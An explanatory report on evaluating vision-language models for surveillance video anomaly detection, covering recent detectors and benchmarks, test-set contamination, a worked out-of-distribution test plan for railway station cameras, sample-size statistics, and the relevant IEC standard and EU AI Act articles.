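Other detectors give the frames and the prompt to a single model and ask for a 1 or a 0. That answer can trigger an alert, but it ranks frames poorly because so many of them tie. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hazard Resemblance*, get a finer score from the numbers the model computes before it picks its next word. If z₁ is the number for "abnormal" and z₀ the number for "normal", the anomaly score is:

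p = e^(z₁) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₀))

The score is 0.5 when the two numbers are equal and 0.73 when z₁ is larger by 1. Every frame in the piece of video gets the same score. Many systems then smooth the scores over time, because a real event rarely lasts for only one piece.

### Why a written definition might help at a new site

Broad pretraining should reduce scene overfitting. Data from a large part of the web presumably includes many petrol stations where nothing happened, so a model pretrained on it should rely less on the location to detect a behaviour.

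Wording the definition separately should also help when sites disagree about what counts as an event. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) formalise this argument in *Language-Guided Open-World Video Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision*. Let V be the video, Z the definition of an anomaly and Y the correct label. They assume that V and Z together determine Y, so P(Y | V, Z) is the same at every site, although P(Y | V) can differ between sites. For example, the correct label for a video of a cyclist depends on whether the definition includes the rule "cycling is forbidden here".

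The proof concerns correct labels, but a real model may ignore or misread the rule. The definition must also include everything that affects the label. Liu, Wu and colleagues give the example of a corridor that is off limits only during exams, so the detector needs the exam timetable as well as the video.

Older vision-language models, at least, do badly when left to define for themselves what behaviour to flag. *As an AI Language Model, “Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police”* (2024) showed home surveillance videos to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and found that their recommendations to call the police didn't match whether a crime was taking place.

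### Weighing a hazard against a harmless explanation

Yin and colleagues' training-free detector, CEAVAD, is designed to avoid flagging things that merely look dangerous. It uses written descriptions of eight hazards, each paired with a harmless lookalike. For example, it pairs fire and explosion with fog, steam and stage smoke, and a vehicle crash with ordinary braking and parking.

The detector scores two seconds of video at a time, using one frame per second. A version of CLIP first scores how well the frames match each description. From each hazard's score, the detector subtracts the score of the better-matching harmless description, either the lookalike or a general description of ordinary activity. It then gives these differences to a second model, Qwen3-VL-8B, along with frames from the two seconds before and after. Qwen is instructed to accept a hazard only if it is visible in the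 middle two seconds and no harmless explanation is adequate.

Yin and colleagues used the same descriptions and settings on all three datasets. In the table, LAVAD and PANDA are earlier detectors of the same kind, and RTFM is a weakly supervised detector trained for each dataset.

| Detector | UCF-Crime, AUC | UBnormal, micro AUC | XD-Violence, AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAVAD | 80.28% | 64.23% | 62.01% |
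| PANDA | 84.89% | 75.78% | 70.16% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B without the hazard pairs | 80.60% | 70.41% | – |
| CEAVAD | 86.15% | 77.55% | 79.52% |
| RTFM | 84.30% | 64.94% | 77.81% |

These results are much better than conventional detectors get on datasets they weren't trained on. On XD-Violence, CEAVAD's average precision is more than twice what Jain and colleagues got from RTFM after training it on UCF-Crime, and slightly higher than RTFM's after training on XD-Violence.

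The scores look less impressive as a source of alerts. Yin and colleagues plotted CEAVAD's scores for the normal and anomalous intervals of UCF-Crime, and the two distributions had an overlap of 0.432, where 0 means complete separation. At any threshold, the hit rate can therefore exceed the false-positive rate by at most 1 − 0.432, or about 57 percentage points. Catching 80% of the anomalous intervals would mean flagging at least 23% of the normal ones, or more than 400 of the 1,800 in an hour of normal video. Merging neighbouring intervals would reduce the number of alerts, but RATP's operators were getting only about one false alert per camera every ten to twelve days.

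### COPRA and the effect of post-processing

*COPRA* (Jacob, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a vision-language model with eight billion parameters separately for each video. A second, trained network takes eight frames as input and generates about a million small parameter changes for the model. The training needs only one label per video and rewards the system for answering correctly in the required format.

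During testing, the model scores overlapping ten-second segments. A retrieval step then refines each segment's score using visually similar footage, and a last step smooths and weights the scores over time. The table gives AUC after each step for InternVL2-8B, both without training and with COPRA trained on UCF-Crime.

| Step | UCF-Crime, untrained | UCF-Crime, COPRA | XD-Violence, untrained | XD-Violence, COPRA |
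|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 64.95% | 71.49% | 71.78% | 75.90% |
| After retrieval | 81.74% | 85.21% | 89.53% | 90.20% |
| After smoothing and weighting | 84.31% | 87.14% | 90.63% | 90.98% |

COPRA scored 90.98% on XD-Violence after training only on UCF-Crime, but little of that score was due to the training, since the untrained model was only 0.35 points behind. Training improved the model's own answers on XD-Violence by 4.12 points, and post-processing made most of that gain redundant.

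Post-processing added almost 19 points to the untrained model's score on XD-Violence, far more than training did. Some of this gain is real, because combining many yes-or-no answers produces a graded score. But mixing scores across a video also makes its frames' scores more alike, and Song and Lee showed that a detector can raise its pooled AUC by telling whole videos apart. Measuring within-video AUC after each step would show how much post-processing helps to find the event.

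The tested set-up would also be hard to run live, because one copy of the model would fall behind the video from one camera. Jacob and colleagues started a new segment every 16 frames, or about every half-second at 30 frames a second, but the untrained model took about 1.06 seconds to answer for each segment.

The UCF-Crime version correctly answered 50.40% of 6,000 multiple-choice questions about traffic accidents, against 49.05% for the untrained model. Its accuracy was 6.67 points higher than the untrained model's on one of the four video sources and 2.09 points lower on another, so these results show little sign of a general ability to recognise trouble.

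### Seven datasets and a changing definition

LaGoVAD, a detector by Liu, Wu and colleagues, takes a written definition of an anomaly along with the video. They trained it on PreVAD, a new collection of 35,279 web videos, and tested it on seven other datasets. One of them, DoTA, contains only traffic anomalies, including accidents.

The table compares it with VadCLIP and with a version of LaGoVAD whose detection scores don't depend on the definition. The figures are AUC, except those for XD-Violence, which are average precision.

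| Tested on | VadCLIP, trained on UCF-Crime | VadCLIP, trained on PreVAD | LaGoVAD without the definition | LaGoVAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-Crime | – | 79.37% | 76.64% | 81.12% |
| XD-Violence | 58.29% | 67.43% | 71.39% | 74.25% |
| MSAD | 88.09% | 89.79% | 88.60% | 90.41% |
| UBnormal | 56.24% | 55.66% | 56.88% | 58.07% |
| DoTA | 50.93% | 50.59% | 61.40% | 62.60% |
| TAD | 74.46% | 85.96% | 83.96% | 89.56% |
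| LAD | 74.29% | 75.02% | 78.02% | 78.91% |

The definition raised the average by 2.6 points. It made almost no difference on PreVAD's own validation videos (69.98% against 69.87%), where the training definition still applied. One would expect this if stating the definition helps with a change of definition. The largest gain, 5.6 points, was on TAD, which counts a pedestrian on the road as an anomaly, although such pedestrians appear in PreVAD's normal videos.

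Scores still range from 58% to 90%. The high score on MSAD is weak evidence that language guidance helps, since VadCLIP reached 88% there after training on UCF-Crime alone. LaGoVAD scored only eight points above chance on UBnormal's animated scenes.

In another test, Liu, Wu and colleagues changed the definition of an anomaly but kept the same videos. They picked five subsets of the anomaly classes in XD-Violence and in MSAD, and treated events outside the chosen subset as normal. On MSAD, LaGoVAD averaged an AUC of 85.6%, and VadCLIP, which gives the same scores whatever the definition, averaged 85.2%. A detector can evidently score well on AUC here by separating any kind of anomaly from ordinary footage. Average precision showed the difference much more clearly, at 40.1% for LaGoVAD and 18.8% for VadCLIP. A stricter test would compare only the included events with the excluded ones, so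 that a detector couldn't score well without using the definition.

### Fixed cameras and body-worn cameras

In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite classify clips of one to three seconds as normal or anomalous, using ShanghaiTech and CHAD, a high-resolution surveillance dataset. With general instructions to look for unusual or unsafe behaviour, the model nearly always answered "normal". With one such prompt, it found 4.5% of the anomalous three-second clips in ShanghaiTech, with no false positives. When the prompt also included the dataset's own list of anomalies, the model found 53.3%, with a precision of 81.2%, and F1 rose from 0.09 to 0.64. The best F1 on CHAD was 0.48.

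This is good evidence that a definition matters, but the exact wording mattered too. Across 13 prompts that all contained the same list of anomalies, F1 on three-second clips ranged from 0.16 to 0.64, and the longest, most detailed prompts tended to do worst. *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* found that light fine-tuning made models less sensitive to the prompt, though fine-tuning removes part of the appeal of using a model without training.

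Distance may be another difficulty. *Thinking with Cameras* (2026) reports that event classification on surveillance footage improved by 33.8% when the system could change the camera's viewpoint instead of watching passively. Most installed cameras can't be steered this way.

Police bodycam footage is even harder because the camera moves with the officer. *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of real encounters between police and civilians, taken from public recordings, with actions labelled second by second. The dataset has 185 hours of footage from Illinois, California, Texas and the District of Columbia, according to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026). Thirty-three students marked whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical attention.

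The team tested 12 models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Qwen 2.5VL. The best got basic details right about 77% of the time on one-minute clips, and the worst were right 11% of the time. Gonzalez Saez-Diez and colleagues found that even Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble recognising a drawn weapon.

Olga Russakovsky, who led the research, attributes the models' errors to training on staged, clear and well-lit video. The explanation is plausible, but the 77% doesn't measure a generalisation gap, which would require a comparison with clear footage of the same actions. Stronger models have come out since those named in the study. The team didn't test the specialised products that police departments already use. Princeton Engineering reports that general models had not substantially improved on this kind of footage even as they improved quickly at coding.

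*BodyCam-VQA* (Gupta, Alex and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with the bodycam maker Axon, also reports that current models often overlook evidence in bodycam footage. Bodycam scores can't be applied to fixed station cameras, but they do show that broad pretraining hasn't made models reliable on every kind of real footage.

### Whether the test videos are new to the model

UCF-Crime's web videos have been public since 2018, so a model pretrained on web video may have seen some of them, perhaps with titles that described what happened. Datasets such as UCA and VAD-Instruct50k also contain descriptions of UCF-Crime videos, written to train language models. If a developer added one of these datasets to a general model's training data, a later "zero-shot" test on UCF-Crime would be partly in-distribution. Neither Yin and colleagues nor Jacob and colleagues report checking for this.

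The label "zero-shot" is used loosely. Yin and colleagues list the detector Holmes-VAU as zero-shot, with an average precision of 87.68% on XD-Violence. Liu, Wu and colleagues left it out of their zero-shot comparison on XD-Violence because its training set contains videos from that dataset. On UBnormal, Holmes-VAU scored only 56.77%. *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (2025) similarly describes AnomalyCLIP as "not strictly zero-shot", because it learns a classifier for the anomaly classes.

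Memorised test videos are unlikely to fully explain the results of training-free detection, although they could have raised the 80.60% that plain Qwen scored on UCF-Crime. CEAVAD uses the same pretrained model as plain Qwen, so memorisation can't easily explain why it scores 5.6 points higher on that dataset. A video can also appear in the pretraining data without the model learning which seconds of it are anomalous. On UBnormal, CEAVAD scored 77.55%, nine points higher than TimeSformer did after training on that dataset. This result is hard to attribute to remembered crime videos because UBnormal is animated.

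### Prompts chosen with the test set in view

A prompt can also carry information from the test set. Liu, Wu and colleagues wrote LaGoVAD's prompts by hand from each test dataset's class names. A real site would also have its own list of events, so this test is realistic for customers who know what to look for, but unrealistic for those who don't. On UCF-Crime, the AUC was 80.44% with the bare class names, 81.12% with the handwritten prompts, and 83.03% with descriptions of the specific event in each video.

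Yin and colleagues tested CEAVAD's sensitivity to wording with two paraphrases of all its descriptions, which they fixed before the test. The original wording did best on every dataset, but only by 0.8 to 1.7 points on the main metrics, so the result is fairly robust. On UCF-Crime, however, one paraphrase scored 84.73%, slightly below PANDA's 84.89%, which means the claim that CEAVAD is the best training-free detector on that dataset depends on the wording.

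A bigger concern is CEAVAD's rule for when to magnify the differences between hazards and harmless explanations. Its AUC on UCF-Crime falls to 80.88% without magnification and to 81.57% when every positive difference is magnified. Nearly all of CEAVAD's advantage over plain Qwen on that dataset therefore depends on this rule, and Yin and colleagues compared the alternatives on the test videos themselves. Their choice of two-second intervals seems less likely to have been tuned to the test videos, since four, six and ten seconds would all have scored slightly higher.

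A station also cannot tell from the AUC results for CEAVAD, COPRA and LaGoVAD where to set its threshold. Gemini tended to answer "normal" in Yao and colleagues' test, so the model's default decision may be a bad choice.

### Edited clips and ordinary hours

People trim web videos to the interesting part before uploading them. Liu, Wu and colleagues calculated that the anomaly fills more than 70% of the running time in 42% of MSAD's test videos and 38% of LAD's. PreVAD's videos last 21 seconds on average. The team tried to correct for the trimming during training by joining anomalous clips to similar-looking normal ones, which raised LaGoVAD's average over the seven datasets from 73.5% to 76.4%.

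UCF-Crime has longer recordings, but the normal intervals that Yin and colleagues analysed total only about nine and a half hours. That is enough to reveal a detector that raises false alerts constantly, but far too little to show whether a detector's false alerts would be as rare as RATP's.

### A test that would separate the explanations

A tester could fix the model, prompt and threshold, then run them on a public benchmark and on new clips from cameras whose footage has never been online. The new clips would have to match the benchmark in event types, picture quality and length. A much lower score on the new clips would suggest that the model had memorised benchmark videos. If the score stayed about the same but the original prompt no longer did better than paraphrases of it, the prompt had probably been fitted to the benchmark.

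The tester would then leave the same system running on the new cameras for weeks. If it did well on the new clips but kept interrupting the operator with false alarms during ordinary hours, the edited video would have inflated its clip results. Passing both stages would be strong evidence that pretraining and a written definition can replace local training.

The same clips would help to explain why newer models score higher. On UCF-Crime, Jacob and colleagues measured an AUC of 64.95% using InternVL2-8B's own answers and 74.77% using those of its successor, InternVL3-8B. The newer model may recognise events better, or it may have been trained on more of the public videos. If it recognises events better, it should show a similar improvement on footage that neither model could have been trained on.

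If testers can't get new footage, they can alter old footage. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) describes a way to check for memorised test items by changing their meaning. For surveillance video, a tester could remove the fire from a clip and leave the building, camera angle and people unchanged. A model that still reported a fire would be relying on the rest of the scene or on its memory of the original.

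## How to build and use an out-of-distribution test set

A railway operator has private footage from the places where the software will run, which most researchers lack. Suppose an operator wants to buy a behaviour detector for 20 cameras at five stations. Each station has two cameras on the platforms, one in the entrance hall and one in a passage. The supplier trained the detector only on footage from other places. The operator wants to know how many events it will detect and how often false alarms will interrupt staff. The results for these stations are hypothetical, but the method would be the same with real ones.

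### Stating what the test covers

Before recording anything, the operator writes down the sites, events and conditions that the result should apply to. The sites are the five stations. The events are a person on the track, a person lying on the ground, a fight and an unattended bag. The conditions include rush hour, late evening, rain, low sun and building work.

Each event needs a definition that a stranger could apply. For example, a person counts as lying on the ground after ten seconds, whether they fell, fainted or went to sleep, but someone sitting against a wall doesn't count. A bag counts as unattended after two minutes with nobody within three metres. Without such definitions, the operator and the supplier will argue about individual alerts after the test, when both have a reason to prefer a particular answer.

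The written statement also limits what anyone can claim later. If it didn't snow during the recording, a good result doesn't show that the detector works in snow.

### Splitting the footage

Testing on a random fifth of the pooled frames makes the score almost meaningless. The chance that both neighbours of a test frame are also in the test set is 0.2², or 4%, so 96% of test frames have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. At 25 frames a second, that neighbour is nearly a copy, so the detector can score well by memorising it.

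The split should therefore separate whole cameras, sites and seasons. Cameras at one station share floors, lighting and passengers, and two cameras on the same platform can record the same incident, so separating cameras alone isn't enough. In this example the operator gives the supplier no training footage, and the supplier confirms in writing that it has none from any of the five stations. If the supplier wanted station footage for training, the operator could provide all the footage from three stations and test on the other two.

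Standard splits of public datasets often break this rule. ShanghaiTech's standard split has the same 13 scenes in its training and test footage, so Lu, Yu and colleagues made their own split for *Few-Shot Scene-Adaptive Anomaly Detection* (2020), with six scenes for training and the other seven for testing.

The operator records two weeks in October, two in January and two in July. The supplier may use the October footage for local calibration, which means adjusting zones, thresholds or the model to the site. The first week recorded in January and the first in July form the test set, and the second week from each month stays sealed for later use. The light, the passengers' clothes and the size of the crowds will have changed since October, as they would in real use.

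If the operator adds real incidents from other railways or from the web, the tester should check for copies, because people cut online recordings into clips and upload them again under new names. All clips from one source recording should stay on the same side of the split. File names won't reveal most copies, but comparing tiny greyscale versions of the frames finds many of them, even after someone has compressed the video again. A person can then inspect the closest matches.

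### Ordinary hours and rare events

Every camera should supply both normal and anomalous footage. Otherwise a detector could do well by recognising the place rather than the behaviour, which is the same shortcut that hard normal videos expose.

The two test weeks contain 280 camera-days, or 6,720 hours of ordinary footage. To count false alerts, staff only need to review the moments when the detector raised an alert. In the French trial, RATP's staff checked doubtful alerts in pairs and looked at neighbouring cameras, according to the Comité d'évaluation.

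Missed events are much harder to find. The 280 camera-days contain about 2.4 million ten-second clips. If staff watch 3,000 random clips without an alert and find no missed event, up to about 0.1% of the clips, or 2,400, could still contain one. Incident logs and ambulance calls will reveal some misses, but the operator has to create most of the known events itself.

Volunteers therefore stage ten falls in front of each camera, or 200 in total, and smaller numbers of the other events. They go onto the track only when the line is closed and the power is off. They stage fights after closing time so no passenger panics or tries to help. They can leave bags during opening hours if staff and police know about it. The volunteers should vary their clothes, their distance from the camera and how they fall, and some should be partly hidden by furniture. They should also tie their shoelaces and sit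 on the floor, so the test includes harmless actions by the same people.

Every staged clip is labelled as staged, and the results list real events separately, because a volunteer may fall differently from someone who faints. If the detector finds 90% of staged falls but only two of nine real ones, the operator should worry, even though nine events are too few for a good estimate of the detection rate for real falls.

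Three annotators mark the start and end of each event without seeing the detector's scores. Written criteria help, but they don't guarantee agreement. One pair of Liu and colleagues' annotators had such criteria, and their agreement was only 0.38, where 1 is perfect. The operator can measure delay from the median start time. It can calculate the hit rate twice, once with the disputed events included and once with only the events that all three annotators marked.

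Footage may not be kept long enough to build a test set. RATP kept the trial footage for 24 hours, which was only long enough to check an alert. An operator that wants to keep passengers' images for months needs a legal basis and strict limits on access.

### Fixing the settings before the test

The supplier chooses the threshold for the out-of-the-box test before anyone runs it. For the calibrated test, staff choose a threshold using only the October footage. Suppose the operator will accept 0.5 false alerts per camera-day for people on the ground, which is ten a day across all 20 cameras. October's 280 camera-days may then contain at most 140 false alerts. Staff pick the lowest threshold that stays within this limit, because it catches the most events.

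They also record the software version, the detection zones, the rule for merging flagged frames into alerts and any written prompt. If someone changes one of these after seeing the results, the January and July footage becomes calibration footage.

A threshold can also fit one kind of event too closely. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019) studied this problem in software that detects pictures unlike those it was trained on. A common test uses the same two datasets, one of familiar pictures and one of outliers, both to set up the software and to score it. The software may then learn only to tell those two datasets apart.

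Shafaei and colleagues' OD-test uses three datasets. The tester sets up the method to separate familiar pictures in the first dataset from outliers in the second, then scores it on outliers from the third. They compared 46 pairs of datasets with 308 combinations of three and found that two-dataset tests can be misleadingly optimistic. On larger, more realistic images, the methods they tested performed close to chance.

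The lesson applies to normal-only detectors too. If staff use staged bags to set the threshold, testing only with bags shows only that the detector can find bags. The test must also include events that weren't used to set the threshold, such as someone pushing a shopping trolley towards the platform edge.

The sealed weeks protect against gradual fitting to the test set, which was a risk even with ActEV's hidden footage. The operator opens them once, to decide on a major new version, and then records a replacement.

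### Two tests and a results table

The detector runs twice on the same test footage, first with the supplier's settings and then after local calibration, so the difference between the two results comes from the calibration. The table shows results for detecting a person lying on the ground, with 40 staged falls and 56 camera-days per station.

| Station | Hit rate, out of the box | Hit rate, calibrated | False alerts per camera-day, out of the box | False alerts per camera-day, calibrated | Precision, calibrated | Median delay, calibrated |
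|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78% | 93% | 1.5 | 0.25 | 30% | 6 s |
| B | 75% | 90% | 3.0 | 0.50 | 20% | 7 s |
| C | 83% | 95% | 1.0 | 0.13 | 30% | 5 s |
| D | 70% | 88% | 2.0 | 0.38 | 16% | 8 s |
| E (worst) | 50% | 55% | 5.0 | 2.00 | 7% | 19 s |
| All | 71% | 84% | 2.5 | 0.65 | 13% | 7 s |

The overall hit rate of 84% doesn't describe any of the stations well. Four are close to 90%, while at station E the detector misses 18 of 40 falls and produces 112 of the 182 false alerts. Calibration helped a lot at the other stations, but at E the detector found only two more falls after it, so changing the threshold again probably won't fix the problem. The cameras there may be too high, or the crowd may hide people on the floor. Leaving E out would reduce the false alerts from 13 a day to five.

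The threshold that gave at most 0.5 false alerts per camera-day in October gave 0.65 in January and July. A test on more October footage would probably have missed this increase.

Precision here is calculated only from the ordinary footage, in which the calibrated detector raised 28 correct alerts and 182 false ones. Adding the 168 staged falls it found would raise precision from 13% to 52%, because volunteers fell far more often than passengers do. Median delay can also mislead because it covers only the events the detector found, so a system that misses every difficult fall can look fast.

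### How certain the results are

Frames from one camera resemble each other, so a large number of them can hold little information. Survey statisticians handle the same problem, for instance with pupils from one school, by calculating an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number per camera and r is the intra-camera correlation. If r is 0, the system's errors on two frames from the same camera are no more alike than its errors on frames from different cameras. If r is 1, the system gets either all the frames from a camera right or all of them wrong.

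An hour of footage at 10 frames a second is 36,000 frames per camera, or 720,000 from all 20 cameras. With r = 0.1, the divisor is 3,601 and the effective sample size is about 200. If the detector flags 10% of normal frames, the 95% margin of error is therefore about 4 percentage points. Treating all 720,000 frames as independent would understate it as 0.07 points.

Recording for longer hardly helps if r stays the same. A second hour from each camera still leaves about 200 observations, because the limit is the number of cameras divided by r. Half an hour from each of 40 cameras would give 400 without increasing the total footage. The formula is a simplification, because neighbouring frames are much more alike than frames from different days. Spreading an hour of recording over several weeks should therefore lower r.

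The tester can get an interval from the test results themselves by resampling cameras. A program draws 20 cameras at random from the 20, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the result from all the footage of the drawn cameras. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. Resampling frames, as Rashidi did, would leave out most of the uncertainty about results on other cameras.

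The right unit to resample depends on the question. If the operator cares only about these 20 cameras, they are the whole population, so the uncertainty is about other days and it should resample days. If it wants to extend the system to a sixth station, it has to treat stations as the unit, and five are very few. Treating the 200 staged falls as independent gives an interval of 79% to 89% for the hit rate, while a standard interval calculated from the five station averages runs from about 64% to 100%. Although the operator has learned a fair amount about its own stations, it still knows very little about how the system would perform at a sixth.

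A perfect result on few events is weak evidence. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in 30 independent events is (1 − p)³⁰. This is still 5% when p is 9.5%, so a detector that catches all 30 could be missing nearly one event in ten. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5% takes 59 independent events without a miss, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. Thirty falls by the same two volunteers on one afternoon provide less evidence than 30 independent events.

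False alerts follow a similar rule. If a detector raises none in T camera-days, its true rate could still be about 3/T. One day without false alerts on 20 cameras is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.15 per camera-day, or three a day across all 20 cameras.

### How much a little local footage can help

Lu and colleagues worked on adapting a detector with only a few frames from a new camera. Their network predicts the next frame from the preceding ones. During training, it takes K samples from one scene, each a short run of frames and the frame that follows, and makes one small change to its parameters:

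θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

L is the prediction error on those samples and α is the size of the step. Training then measures how well the updated network predicts other frames from the same scene, and adjusts the starting parameters θ so that this single step works well for many scenes. For a new camera, the installer only has to repeat the step. The table gives AUC without adaptation, with ordinary fine-tuning, and with this method.

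| Trained on | Tested on | No adaptation | Fine-tuning, K = 10 | Lu and colleagues, K = 1 | Lu and colleagues, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech, 6 scenes | ShanghaiTech, 7 others | 70.11% | 71.59% | 74.51% | 77.36% |
| ShanghaiTech | Ped2 | 81.95% | 91.11% | 91.19% | 92.80% |
| ShanghaiTech | Avenue | 71.43% | 77.77% | 76.58% | 78.79% |
| UCF-Crime | Ped2 | 62.53% | 78.32% | 83.08% | 90.21% |
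| UCF-Crime | Avenue | 64.32% | 70.61% | 72.62% | 79.02% |

Ten samples recovered much of the loss, especially after training on UCF-Crime, whose scenes look least like the test footage. They didn't recover all of it on Avenue, where the same network scored 85.8% after full training on Avenue's own footage. A better detector can also reduce the need for adaptation. Two years later, zxVAD beat the adapted network on Ped2 and Avenue without any local footage, though not on Ped1.

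Lu and colleagues adapted the network to the first frames of a video and tested it on the remaining frames. Their test doesn't show whether a detector adapted on Monday morning still works on Saturday night or in January. The station test checks this by leaving months between calibration and testing.

### Detectors that keep adapting

Test-time adaptation changes a model while it is in use, without labels. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes the method as established for classifying images but barely explored for locating objects in them, and lists collapse after adapting to one or a few images among the open problems. Sacilotti and dos Santos (2026) note in *Test-Time Adaptation via Dual Distillation for Videos Under Severe Distribution Shifts* that video adds another difficulty because successive frames are so similar. Their system adapts only a small added module, and they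 tested it on recognising actions, not anomalies.

*Test-time Reinforcement Learning for Anomalous Video Understanding* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model. The model answers a multiple-choice question about a clip three times, then answers a reworded version three times. If most answers to both versions agree, the clip counts as reliable enough to learn from. Training then rewards the answers with the most support, giving more weight to those the model produced with less uncertainty. The updated model then gives its final answer and moves on to the next clip.

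The table gives accuracy before and after adaptation when the model answered without writing out its reasoning. Li and colleagues adapted the model only on the multiple-choice questions, and then also asked it to classify clips as normal or anomalous.

| Clips from | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Normal or anomalous, before | Normal or anomalous, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
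| MSAD | 85.83% | 92.50% | 79.17% | 87.50% |
| UCF-Crime | 91.63% | 92.83% | 64.54% | 78.88% |
| ECVA | 85.58% | 91.46% | 52.83% | 64.88% |

The largest multiple-choice gain, from 75.81% to 90.00%, came on ECVA when the model wrote out its reasoning. That version improved less, from 49.89% to 56.83%, at judging whether a clip is anomalous, which matters more to a station.

These gains hold for a shuffled collection of short clips, but nearly every hour of station footage is normal, so a model that learns from its own majority answer would mostly be trained to answer "normal". If it usually mistakes a fallen person for luggage, training on the majority answer would reinforce the mistake. Accuracy also depended on how many clips the model adapted to at a time, falling on MSAD from 92.92% with one clip to 88.75% with eight.

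If the supplier's product keeps adapting, the tester should play the test weeks in order and spread the staged falls across them. Comparing hit rates from the first and last days would show whether the detector has gradually stopped responding. If the product adapts only during installation, the supplier can freeze it after October and test it like any other product.

### Estimating performance without labels

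Labelling is expensive, so operators would like to estimate performance at a new station from unlabelled footage. They can estimate the number of false alerts fairly well because real events are rare, which makes the total number of alerts only slightly higher than the number of false ones. If the detector runs silently for a week and raises 300 alerts, staff know before reviewing any that at most 300 were false.

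Overall accuracy is harder to estimate. One approach uses the detector's confidence. Suppose the detector classifies 90% of labelled clips correctly, and its confidence exceeds 0.7 on 90% of all labelled clips. If its confidence exceeds 0.7 on only 75% of clips from a new station, the estimated accuracy there is 75%. This works only if confidence falls as errors become more common, but Shafaei and colleagues point out that image classifiers often give confident answers for kinds of objects they were never trained on.

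Disagreement between two detectors sets a minimum for their average error rate. If they give opposite answers on 4% of clips, one of them must be wrong each time, so the average is at least 2%. It could be much higher, because detectors trained on the same public videos may make the same mistakes.

None of these methods can estimate the hit rate. If one clip in 10,000 shows an event, a detector that never raises an alert is right 99.99% of the time. Raw footage also doesn't show local rules, such as whether cycling is allowed in a passage. Label-free estimates are useful for deciding which station to test first, but someone still has to stage events there.

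### Checks after installation

A test result applies to the cameras as they were during the test. Software can compare each camera's picture with a reference image every day and warn staff if pillars and platform edges have shifted in the picture or the lens is dirty. This would catch the displaced detection zones that caused errors in France. The OD-test rule also applies to this software, so if the installer sets it up with blurred pictures, the test should use a different fault, such as a camera that someone has turned.

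Staff should also track the number of alerts per camera, although a drop to zero is harder to notice than a sudden rise. A camera that normally produces 0.3 alerts a day will produce none for ten days about 5% of the time, so a detector could stop working for more than a week before anyone had reason to suspect it. A much clearer check is to have a volunteer lie down in front of each camera once a month, after closing time.

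RATP kept a register of malfunctions during the French trial, and its technical team analysed each one afterwards. Such a register is most useful if it also records new furniture, repairs, changed settings and software updates, because staff can then see what happened just before performance changed. After a major update, the operator runs the old and new versions on the sealed footage and compares the results for each station, because a new version that is better on average could still be worse at station B.

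### What the standard and the law require

The international standard IEC 62676-6, *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (February 2026), covers the testing and grading of software that analyses surveillance video in real time. It divides the task into core capabilities, such as classifying objects and detecting the direction of movement, and complex ones, such as detecting loitering, a person down or an abandoned object. It adds degrees of difficulty for conditions such as night, camera shake and partly hidden targets. It also lists footage libraries, including public databases. A supplier may have trained on public footage, so a buyer should ask which footage a grade is based on and still test the software at its own stations.

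CENELEC, the European body for electrical standards, approved the text without changes on 25 March 2026. Its members must adopt it nationally by 30 April 2027 and withdraw conflicting standards by 30 April 2029, according to the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026).

Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act apply to high-risk systems. The National Law Review lists law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas, so whether a station's detector is high-risk depends on who uses it and for what. The July 2026 amendment narrowed the term "safety component", which is used in deciding whether some systems are high-risk. Under recital 7 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software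 meant only to improve service efficiency doesn't qualify.

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative. The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as the intended purpose requires, according to the European Commission's *Article 10* page. A provider that has trained and tested its system on data reflecting that setting should be presumed to meet this second requirement, according to *Recital 122*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya.

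Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Systems that continue to learn after installation must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later learning. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the requirements are currently due to start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

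Neither article sets a minimum hit rate or number of cameras, and Article 15 doesn't prescribe a metric. A supplier might declare only a single average, so the purchase contract should require per-station results and the fixed threshold, and give the operator the right to retest.
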